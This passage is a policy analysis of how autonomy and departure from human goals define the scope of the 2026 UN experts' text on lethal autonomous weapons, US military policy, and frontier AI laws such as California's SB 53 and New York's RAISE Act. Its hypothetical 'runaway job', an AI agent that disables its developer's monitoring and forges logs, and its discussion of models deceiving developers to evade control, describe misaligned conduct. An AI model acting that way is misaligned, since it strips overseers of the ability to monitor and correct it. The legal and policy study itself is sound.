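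For the department, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It doesn't promise to eliminate failures. The directive notes that, without the requirement to accomplish the mission, one could achieve the lowest risk by never attacking anything.

### The American argument from commanders' intent

In the 2018 paper, the United States told the GGE that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It regarded "human control" as the wrong thing to measure. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. The paper gives the example of a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into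 the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot.

The United States applied the same reasoning to weapons that can sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them, and listed the HARM as an example. It argued that this self-guidance "does not amount to a delegation of decision-making from humans to machines", because the programming and sensors carry out the intentions of the forces using the weapon.

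The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) made the argument more precise with three scenarios. In the first, an operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile that uses its own sensors to reach it. The legal analysis is almost the same as for a simpler missile. In the second, the weapon's sensors help the operator decide what to attack, and the operator has to give the sensors' assessment appropriate weight. Striking immediately would be unreasonable if the sensors had a high rate of false alarms, there was no urgency and other evidence contradicted the assessment.

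In the third scenario, the one that matters for the obedient drone, a commander activates a weapon that selects targets the commander didn't know about when activating it, such as a protective system that shoots down any rockets that arrive. No one intends to hit a particular rocket, but the United States argued that a general intention can satisfy the requirement of distinction if the commander means to attack military objectives and the weapon identifies them reliably. For proportionality, the commander has to assess the risk to civilians from activating the weapon. Precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms may also be necessary.

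The obedient drone can meet this standard, because it destroys only the type of radar its commander means to destroy, in the intended area. The directive still classes it as an autonomous weapon that needs two rounds of senior approval, although those approvals are supposed to produce weapons that behave this way. The drone that adds radars to its list fails even the generous version of the test, because its commander had no intention, general or specific, to destroy the added radars.

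If American policy were laid out like the invented three-article agreement, operational autonomy would be in Article 1 and fidelity to human intention in Article 3. There would be no Article 2 because, as the Congressional Research Service stresses, the policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from a privacy group, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

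It is unclear whether the department issued a revised directive by then or has done so since. In a paper that cites web pages as they stood on 19 August, Sari still treats the 2023 text as current. Congress should at least learn of any revision, because a law for the 2024 budget year requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

The memorandum does not prescribe a new definition of autonomy. It says the update should ensure that the forces adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. It also seeks to prevent any company or adversary from disabling or materially altering a system on which the forces depend, a point related to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. These provisions extend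 the existing concern with fidelity. Under the memorandum, a system that refused orders because of a restriction built in by its maker would be a problem in much the same way as one that malfunctioned.

Just Security recommends clarifying the definitions while keeping their basic structure. Besides the scattered tanks, it discusses AI agents that propose or carry out several steps of an operation before any weapon fires. If a network of software does most of the selecting and the drone only flies to the chosen target, a definition of an autonomous *weapon system* may not cover the software. Sari's account of selection as a series of steps points to the same weakness. The question is becoming more pressing because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and has set near-term deadlines for the work, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines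 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Is fidelity to lawful intent a good standard?

The best argument for the American standard is that the law of war gives duties to people, not machines, and a commander can comply only if the weapon does what the commander intends. Judging weapons by whether they carry out that intent also covers every kind of dangerous departure, including those caused by software bugs and enemy decoys, without requiring anyone to decide whether the machine has goals or understands them.

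The United States also made a humanitarian argument. Its 2018 paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, presented automated targeting as a way to hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The 2019 paper added that a weapon that recognises enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage, in which case using it might even be a precaution the commander ought to take. This argument is persuasive when the weapon would replace a minefield, but less so when the commander would otherwise not attack.

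The standard becomes weaker as the intention becomes more general. Fidelity is a demanding test when a commander orders a drone to destroy one radar on one hill, but many strikes would be faithful to an order to destroy enemy vehicles across a province, including some that the commander would have called off after seeing the target. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that has yet to find one. The commander of the obedient drone can check the type of radar before launch, but if several might be in the search area, the commander cannot check the particular one that the drone will choose.

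The United States anticipated this kind of objection by pointing out that armies may lawfully lay anti-tank mines without intending to destroy any specific tank. But the comparison also helps critics of the US position, because states wrote a separate CCW protocol restricting mines rather than leaving them to the general law of war. If an autonomous weapon resembles a mine in relying on a general intention, that is some reason to give it special rules too.

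A weapon's fidelity to its user's intention also does not make that intention lawful. The 2018 paper denied that a machine must be able to judge whether something is a military objective, and left that judgment to the people using it. The directive accordingly requires them to follow the law of war. This is reasonable for forces with good training, legal advisers and courts that punish violations. Where those are missing, a more faithful weapon makes a criminal order more likely to succeed.

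Critics doubt that the American safeguards are strict enough even at home. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, discusses a review the clinic carried out with Human Rights Watch and warns that the directive could facilitate the development of autonomous weapons instead of controlling it. The department itself decides which level of human judgment is "appropriate" and which level of failure is "acceptable", and outsiders have seen little of how it does so. But a fixed level for every weapon would make little sense, since a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles need different amounts of human judgment. The vagueness would be easier to defend if the department published more of its decisions. Congress has moved some way towards this by requiring annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment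 of lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive binds only the American military, and the United States has used it to argue against binding anyone else. In 2018 the United States told the GGE that new technology could soon make international standards obsolete, and that states should exchange practices and review their own weapons. It later told the UN that the law of war already provides the applicable framework for military AI. American forces are subject to that law, but the Defense Department still thought they needed realistic testing, limits on time and area, and two rounds of senior approval before fielding a weapon like the obedient drone.

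## The UN experts' 2026 wording: capability decides, not purpose or disobedience

In September 2026, the GGE adopted by consensus a report that characterises LAWS by what they can do. All 128 parties to the CCW agreed to the text, including the United States, which still opposed binding rules (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026). The scope term in paragraph 25 covers both a drone that obeys its target list and one that changes it. A separate clause on mission parameters addresses the concern about weapons that rewrite their orders.

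The text is a non-binding set of elements that states may turn into rules, and the Review Conference in November left open whether the resulting instrument will be binding. Paragraph 25 still matters because the United States, Russia and China have all accepted it and negotiators will probably start from it.

### From the first drafts to paragraph 25

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" between rounds of talks. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will includes a version from 26 November 2024 in its archive, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In the early drafts, a weapon qualified if it could identify or select a target and then engage it. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, it had to identify, select and engage the target. That change excluded, for example, a weapon that chooses among targets people have already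 identified.

Norway called the change "a big concession" on 31 August 2026, according to the automatic United Nations (2026) transcript of that morning's debate. It could accept the change because another sentence in the draft kept the obedient drone in scope. Under that sentence, a weapon could be a LAWS even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

During 2026 the chair added an exclusion for weapons whose targets people have chosen, and most of the later argument was about its size.

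| Version | Change | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|
| Early drafts, from November 2024 | A weapon identifies or selects a target, and engages it | The broadest version |
| December 2025 | It must identify, select and engage, but a human may set the target parameters | Drops weapons that do only part of the targeting, keeps the obedient drone |
| March 2026 | Excludes weapons if personnel choose the specific target or targets | Drops a missile fired at a chosen tank |
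| June 2026 | Extends the exclusion to a "group of targets" | Could drop almost any weapon with a target list, depending on what "group" means |
| 11 August 2026 | Changes this to a "specific group of targets" | Narrows the exclusion again |
| 31 August 2026 | Proposes adding "with lethal force" and "the moment of engagement" | Lethal force could narrow the scope, and the timing condition would widen it |
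| 4 September 2026 | Uses the words "is capable of" | Makes capability decisive, whatever the weapon's purpose |

Delegations also disagreed about which components belong to a weapon. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Russia wanted this to cover systems whose sensors, command equipment and launchers are separate units, while Israel feared it would also cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely relies on. The chair suggested referring to components that "operate together", and by the end of 31 August he thought the group was close to consensus on that wording. It would largely close the loophole UNIDIR described, in which no single component can select and attack a target but the combination can. Australia understood, however, that software that only supplies information to a LAWS would stay outside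 the definition.

### Capability instead of purpose

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put several understandings on the record a few hours before the group adopted the report. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. He added that neither a weapon's intended purpose nor its main function decides whether it is a LAWS, and that the group had considered proposals to use such criteria but had not adopted them. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, saying it would not discuss paragraph 25.

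China had made the most restrictive of these proposals. On the afternoon of 31 August, it asked to limit LAWS to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. It did not want the text to cover, for example, a device that lights up or marks battlefield targets and might kill someone in extreme circumstances. Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to", arguing that a weapon's design shows its intended use and that the CCW's existing protocols use similar language.

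The chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found was also very effective against tanks. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove. It argued that engineers build most weapons to produce a physical effect, and that a test of design intent would limit the text to anti-personnel weapons. The two radar-hunting drones support this objection, because the same airframe and warhead could be used to hunt people with a different target list.

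The chair's afternoon draft almost brought purpose back into the definition by dropping "can" and referring to components that "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. Ireland pointed out that this could describe what the designers intended instead of what the system might do. The United Kingdom, Russia, Pakistan and the United States also wanted "can" restored. "Is capable of" means the same as "can" and is harder to misread.

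The UN experts' wording also differs from the American directive, under which a weapon can be semi-autonomous because its users intend it to attack only targets an operator has selected. Under paragraph 25, an army cannot take a drone out of scope just by declaring that it intends to leave the autonomous mode off.

The dispute over lethality was also about capability. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force or death. Panama asked whether a weapon would fall outside the characterisation if the civilian it hit lost a limb but survived. Pakistan and Norway objected to any test based on results, because under such a test nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had fired. If "lethal" describes what a weapon is able to do, the weapon can be classified before it fires, and a drone that can kill remains a LAWS even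 when it destroys an unattended radar. A separate subparagraph has said much the same since December 2025. The chair's mention of the manner of engagement suggests that the adopted wording kept some reference to force, to be read as describing capability.

South Africa proposed that the characterisation require a LAWS to be able to "positively identify" its target, hoping to make the weapons more reliable. Norway agreed that states should demand this ability of LAWS, but not in the characterisation, because that would exempt weapons that identify their targets badly. The old British test likewise exempted weapons that fell short of its standard.

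In that day's debate nobody, not even China, proposed that a weapon system must learn or disobey to count as a LAWS. China had once defined LAWS partly by their evolution beyond human expectations.

### How much does the exclusion exempt?

Under paragraph 25(a), a weapon can be a LAWS even if a human designed or programmed it, or determined a set of potential targets "or characteristics thereof". It is not a LAWS, however, when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets.

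Commanders usually describe groups by their characteristics. If "tanks of this model" is a specific group, the exclusion sentence cancels the inclusion sentence, and Pakistan warned that the characterisation would then capture "very little". The ICRC's delegate proposed "group of specific targets" instead, so that a human would have to determine each target in the group. Switzerland, Austria, Brazil and Bangladesh were among the states that supported this, but Russia would not accept it. The chair kept his own word order because he thought the alternative would treat every member of the group as an individual target, and the word "group" would then add nothing.

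His understanding of 4 September partly met the objection. Under it, a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". Specifying a category or class does not take the weapon out of scope if the weapon determines what to attack within it.

On this explanation, the obedient drone is a LAWS because its commander chose only a type of radar. As under the American directive, the result would change if the commander sent the same drone against radars that reconnaissance had already located. The drone follows its orders on both missions, so its obedience does not affect whether the text covers it.

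Now suppose reconnaissance finds twelve tanks in an orchard, and the commander sends a drone with six missiles against them. The drone decides which six tanks to hit, in what order and when. The planners identified this particular formation, so the drone is not a LAWS in this attack, although no human chose any of the six. If the commander had ordered it to hunt for that model of tank within twenty kilometres, the drone would have been a LAWS.

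The exemption is therefore limited to what people have already found. The text still covers the case that Pakistan considered central, a munition sent over a wide area to look for a category of object. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because planners who have identified a formation have had a chance to check that it is military. But the exemption could still be large, because in a war where observation drones watch the front all day, armies attack many formations that somebody has already seen.

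The exclusion also becomes harder to justify the longer the weapon waits. Brazil explained that it was meant for "fire-and-forget" weapons, which work for a relatively short time after launch. A munition that circles for hours or days may attack in circumstances its operators never considered. If the drone waits over the orchard for two days, a medical team may arrive and some crews may surrender in that time. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

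The chair tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", which Pakistan called the most important improvement in the text. Singapore replied that nobody can fix the exact moment of impact in advance, even for an ordinary missile or torpedo. Türkiye objected that the additional condition would bring loitering and fire-and-forget munitions into scope. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances" and the United States "the timing of the attack", while India thought the matter belonged among the rules on use. The understandings the chair recorded on 4 September mention neither timing nor circumstances. If the exclusion depends only on the choice of targets, the text does not cover the drone over the orchard, however long it flies.

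The exemption is most troubling when the targets are people. If the commander knows that a company of 120 soldiers is in a wood and sends a swarm against it, each drone may pick out individual soldiers over several hours. The company is a particular formation that the personnel identified, so the swarm appears to fall outside paragraph 25 even though no human selected any of the people it kills. France stressed that leaving a weapon out of the characterisation creates no legal void, because IHL still governs its use. That is correct, and IHL protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but the additional measures for LAWS, such as limits on duration and a way to deactivate the weapon, would not apply. For this reason, New Zealand wanted states to read the exclusion narrowly, and without implying that the excluded weapons escape otherwise relevant safeguards.

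Norway could accept leaving the relationship between the two sentences unclear, as "constructive ambiguity" for later negotiators to settle. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits this part of the text.

### The clause on mission parameters

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 dealt with goal departure in a list of measures for keeping human judgement and control. Under the draft, states should ensure that a LAWS cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone that adds radars to its own target list makes such a modification. In the invented three-article agreement, the clause would belong in Article 3, with the other conditions for using weapons the agreement already covers.

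The clause stayed in the 2026 redraft, but its threshold changed. INHR, which runs expert dialogues on military AI, described the August version as requiring human authorisation for "substantial changes to mission parameters". On 3 September the chair changed the wording to "material" because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. The new word isn't obviously clearer. Adding a type of target would be material on any sensible reading, but ten more minutes of flight might not be.

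On 31 August, Türkiye objected that the chair's deletion of the words "while active in an operational context" could extend the clause's requirement to a weapon's whole life cycle. It also argued that weapons need some freedom to finish their missions or defend themselves when jamming or a cyberattack disrupts their communications. By 4 September the clause had become paragraph 36(d). Türkiye then stated its understanding that the paragraph lets a weapon act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, as long as it stays within limits that a human authorised beforehand.

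Under that reading, a drone may correct its steering for a worn propeller, which the French test of 2021 might have prohibited. It may also learn to find silent radars by following truck tracks, which would meet China's evolution criterion. Neither changes the mission, so the mission-parameters clause is the closest of the three tests to goal departure as a commander would understand it.

Self-protection is a harder case. Suppose an anti-aircraft gun fires at the obedient drone, and the drone destroys the gun although guns are not on its target list. If the commander authorised self-defence before launch, the attack is within the mission parameters, but nobody has checked what is beside the gun. A commander could also authorise attacks on any military object in the sector, and the drone would then rarely need to change its list. Türkiye's reading is reasonable, since a weapon that keeps to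 its orders hasn't modified them, but it means the clause restricts the weapon no more than its orders do.

Paragraph 36(d) applies only to LAWS. Suppose the drone sent to the orchard can replace its targets without approval, so if it cannot find the twelve tanks, it might put a nearby column of trucks on its list instead. Given the chair's emphasis on capability, the better reading is that this drone should count as a LAWS from the start, because its planners have not really determined what it will engage. One could argue instead that the planners chose a specific group, so the mission was outside the text and paragraph 36(d) never applied. The drone would then become a LAWS, if at all, only by disobeying.

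| Case | Is it a LAWS? | Does it satisfy the mission-parameters clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Doubtful, since a pressure plate arguably neither identifies nor selects | It has no parameters that it could change |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes, its list names a type | Yes, its software is fixed |
| Swarm with commander's intent | Yes, "enemy vehicles" is a class | Yes, while it keeps to the order |
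| Drone that learns in flight | Yes | No, unless a human approves the new target |
| Drone with fixed software, sent against one identified formation | No, the planners determined the group | The clause does not apply |
| Software agent | No, it is not a weapon | The clause does not apply |

A weapon can depart from human goals without any change to its mission parameters, as when a faulty sensor causes a missile to hit the wrong ship. INHR warned the GGE that a weapon can remain nominally under human control while "pursuing objectives in ways that the commander did not intend". It was referring to agentic systems, which perceive, remember, decide and act by themselves, and it recommended safeguards against "goal drift", including clear mission boundaries and ways for people to slow, pause or stop the system. This was the day's most direct discussion of goal departure, but INHR presented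 it as a problem of controlling weapons and did not suggest that only drifting weapons are autonomous.

For such failures the text relies on other provisions, especially the ban on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Those provisions became weaker in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to its United Nations transcript, that the text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. For a learning weapon, this is a looser requirement than predictability.

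Paragraph 36(d) probably also remained a recommendation. In December 2025 the measures were ones states "should" ensure, and Türkiye's list of paragraphs containing "must" in the final text does not include 36, although Türkiye did not present the list as complete.

### The missing ban on targeting people

In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC called the draft elements "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty and paragraph 25 a "workable and principled definition". It mainly criticized the draft for lacking a ban on targeting people and for no longer limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

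The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating IHL. It was concerned about civilians and about fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expected that such weapons, once developed, might spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The limit on objects addresses the related problem that some targets, unlike warships, are military only for a time. Soldiers may use a civilian bus for one journey, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

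These dangers exist even if the weapon obeys, as when a drone kills a soldier who is raising his hands. The proposed ban would cover LAWS triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and LAWS whose target profile represents people. It would apply to weapons "designed or used" this way, so a user who gave an anti-vehicle drone a human target profile would also violate it.

The exclusion in paragraph 25 could weaken even this ban. As the ICRC worded it, the ban would apply only to LAWS, and the swarm sent against an identified company of soldiers may not qualify. Because the ban would also cover development, it might still apply to a swarm that can hunt people by type. Negotiators who want to protect soldiers from autonomous attack would do better to extend the ban expressly to attacks on chosen groups of people.

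At the September session, Sri Lanka and the Holy See also asked for a ban on targeting humans, but the group did not agree on one. The ICRC returned to the subject on its law blog on 3 December, after the Review Conference. Its post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), calls on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

### Broad scope, lighter duties

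The scope stayed fairly broad, but the final text contains fewer duties. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version also omits references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It refers only to IHL where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole.

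The text kept the requirement of human control, worded as "control and human judgment". *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that at the previous session, in March, the United States had proposed replacing human control with "good faith human judgement and care", and many delegations had resisted. Austria later told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had brought in changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Austria still wanted to negotiate from the text, as did 75 other states by Human Rights Watch's count. Seventy of these 76 states are parties to the CCW and form a majority of its members, but the CCW decides by consensus.

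Türkiye joined the consensus with the most detailed reservations on record. It stated that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. It added that its acceptance did not mean those duties are customary law binding on everyone. In its view, human control does not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of use, and nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research or oblige a state to share source code or training data. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a legally binding instrument. Türkiye can therefore accept that the obedient drone is a LAWS without accepting any new duty to test it, limit its flight or keep its target list fixed.

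## Rules and company policies for frontier AI

Most rules for frontier AI define their scope by the amount of computing power used to train a model, a criterion with no counterpart in the weapons talks. This criterion applies whether or not the model obeys. The rules address disobedience later, in their lists of dangers that developers must plan for and incidents they must report.

Three kinds of fact can trigger a duty under these rules:

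- *Capability or scale*: what a model is able to do, or how much computing power its developer used to train it.
- *Action without human oversight*: the model does something harmful while nobody supervises it, whoever wanted it done.
- *Goal departure*: the model escapes its developer's control, for example.

The software agent that spends several days rewriting a program can illustrate all of them. In the *ordinary job*, it delivers the new version and stops. In the *ordered attack*, a user tells the same agent to break into a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records, and it does. In the *runaway job*, the user asks only for the rewrite, but the developer's monitoring software slows the agent, so the agent switches off the software and forges the logs to hide this.

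### "Other than at the request of a user"

The clearest example in American legislation of a rule triggered by departure from human goals is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". It apparently did not treat "autonomously" as implying disobedience, since the rest of the phrase would then have been unnecessary.

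Taken alone, the clause covers much harmless behaviour, such as when an agent rewriting a program installs a compiler that its user never mentioned. The bill filtered out such cases by counting only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a *critical harm*, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The runaway job might still count, because a model that disables its monitor during a routine task could also do so during a dangerous one.

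The ordered attack would not have been an incident under this clause, because a user requested it. But the bill listed three other kinds of incident: the theft, malicious use or escape of a model's weights; the critical failure of controls; and unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm. An ordered attack large enough to cause critical harm would probably have counted as unauthorised use, since developers' terms of service normally forbid such attacks.

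The bill's main duties applied, whether or not an incident had occurred, to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to large fine-tuned versions of them. Developers had to be able to shut such a model down completely, follow a written safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included attacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried them out or only gave precise instructions, and regardless of who was supervising. It also included serious crimes that a model committed with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the three-article agreement, the bill would have put scale in Article 1 and goal departure in Article 3.

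New York's legislature used the same twelve words the following year, at the start of the list of incidents in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces that version as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). As in California, the incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A separate part of the act covered crimes by a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention".

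The 2025 text of the act defined artificial intelligence as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". On a very literal reading, the act did not cover a model that set its own objectives. A court would have been unlikely to accept that reading, but the wording shows that a law's definitions can also wrongly exclude systems with their own goals.

The other detail favoured developers of obedient systems. The act attributed harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. A developer could therefore have tried to blame the user for an attack the user had ordered, but would have had nobody to blame if the system had run out of control.

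New York then replaced the text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole article and substitutes definitions from a newer Californian law, SB 53. It removes the incident of unrequested behaviour and the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The new definition of artificial intelligence refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", regardless of who defined them.

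The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers have no duties under it yet. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The act's history fits this pattern. New York seems to have dropped the goal-departure trigger as part of a general retreat, and nothing in the new text suggests that lawmakers had come to think disobedience unimportant.

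### How SB 53 separates oversight from obedience

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group whose recommendations SB 53 tries to put into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The act has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, without the cost test of the vetoed bill. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. An AI model only has to be a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so a covered model may have a lot of autonomy or a little.

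The central term is *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things in that incident:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
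- engage "in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore lists unsupervised conduct separately from evading control, and any one item is enough. A model that meets the first item by helping with a weapon is doing what its user wants. A model that attacks a hospital overnight while its user sleeps meets the second, even if it follows its instructions exactly. Only the third item, evading the control of the developer or user, requires a departure from what somebody wanted. Because of the "or", an agent that a user has talked out of its safety restrictions may meet this item by evading its developer, even though it obeys the user.

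Suppose a gang uses the agent to attack a chain of hospitals, and a skilled member reads and approves every command before the agent runs it. The attack doesn't fit the second item, because a human really does oversee the agent. The agent also isn't evading its user's control, and no weapon of mass destruction is involved, so a billion dollars of damage might fall outside the definition. The vetoed bill had no such gap for critical infrastructure, since it covered models that conducted attacks or only explained how to carry them out.

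A court might close the gap by reading "meaningful" oversight as oversight that aims to prevent harm. Even without that reading, the gap may matter little in practice, because a developer that assesses whether its model could attack hospitals unsupervised will learn most of what it needs to know about supervised attacks. The gang is also committing ordinary crimes. Still, the definition is hard to defend as policy, because it excludes an obedient system when it is most tightly controlled but covers the same system when it is controlled more loosely.

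The difference between obedient and disobedient systems is bigger in SB 53's duty to report *critical safety incidents*, which covers four kinds of incident. Three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

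| Event | Vetoed California bill and RAISE of 2025 | SB 53 and amended RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| A model does something dangerous that no user requested | An incident if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | An incident if the model deceives its developer and shows a materially increased risk, or after harm |
| Somebody misuses an obedient model and fails to do damage | Possibly an incident, as unauthorised use that increases the risk | Not an incident |
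| Somebody steals the weights | An incident if it increases the risk | An incident only after death or injury |
| Safety controls fail badly | An incident if it increases the risk | Not an incident in itself |

Under SB 53, the developer of the runaway agent might have to report the forged logs within fifteen days, even if the rewritten program works perfectly. But if a user orders the agent to shut down a city's water supply and a firewall stops it after it reaches the control room, the developer has nothing to report. So although the term that sets the law's scope does not require a departure from human goals, the law comes close to requiring one for near misses.

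A reasonable defence of leaving out attempted misuse is that security companies and the police already look for attacks by people, whereas a developer may be the only one able to notice that its model is deceiving it. But this argument supports including the deception clause more than it supports leaving out attempted misuse. The developer holds the record of what the user asked and what the agent did, so it is often the first to know about an attempted attack as well.

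The deception clause also covers only deception of the developer, and only when the aim is to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It doesn't cover an agent that tells its user a new program has passed every test when it has failed several.

Other parts of SB 53 cover both kinds of danger. Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how they assess and address capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must cover their internal use of models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The word "including" means that the duty also extends to internal models that circumvent nothing. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not plan under this law for a model that faithfully carries out a lawful federal operation, however destructive.

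Illinois followed with its own frontier AI safety law in July 2026. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes much the same definition of catastrophic risk, including an AI evading control. Large developers must publish their frameworks from 2028. According to another firm, Wilson Sonsini, the law is also the first state AI law to require independent audits of compliance. An auditor can check a developer's preparations for an attack that someone orders an AI to carry out as easily as its preparations for an AI job that runs out of control.

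A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act of 2026, would reverse the asymmetry in reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the three state laws and finds that its definition of a reportable incident does not require actual harm but does not cover a model that deceives its developer. Developers could therefore have to report a near miss with an obedient system but might not have to report the forged logs. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it in that form, the deception clauses of California, New York and Illinois could lapse with the rest of their laws. Combining the federal and state lists of reportable incidents would be better than using either alone.

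### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes learning after deployment optional, as it is in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of autonomous weapons. A recital, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and an ability to operate without human intervention. This is operational autonomy, which the agent has in the ordinary job, the ordered attack and the runaway job.

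*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the EU AI Act's requirements for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most AI agents are AI systems, but they aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent marketed for rewriting programs probably isn't, and a user secretly ordering it to attack a hospital wouldn't change that. Even for high-risk systems, the EU has postponed the requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

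Ordinary European product law leaves a gap for the ordered attack because it relies on intended use, not because the agent obeys. An agent whose maker openly sold it for sorting job applicants would be high-risk even if it did exactly what every employer asked. China and Israel wanted the same reliance on purpose in the weapons talks, and the group's chair resisted it. This reliance works better in product law, since most sellers of a hiring tool have good reason to say what it is for.

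The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. A model has *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on criteria that include its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model can therefore qualify without being especially autonomous or ever disobeying.

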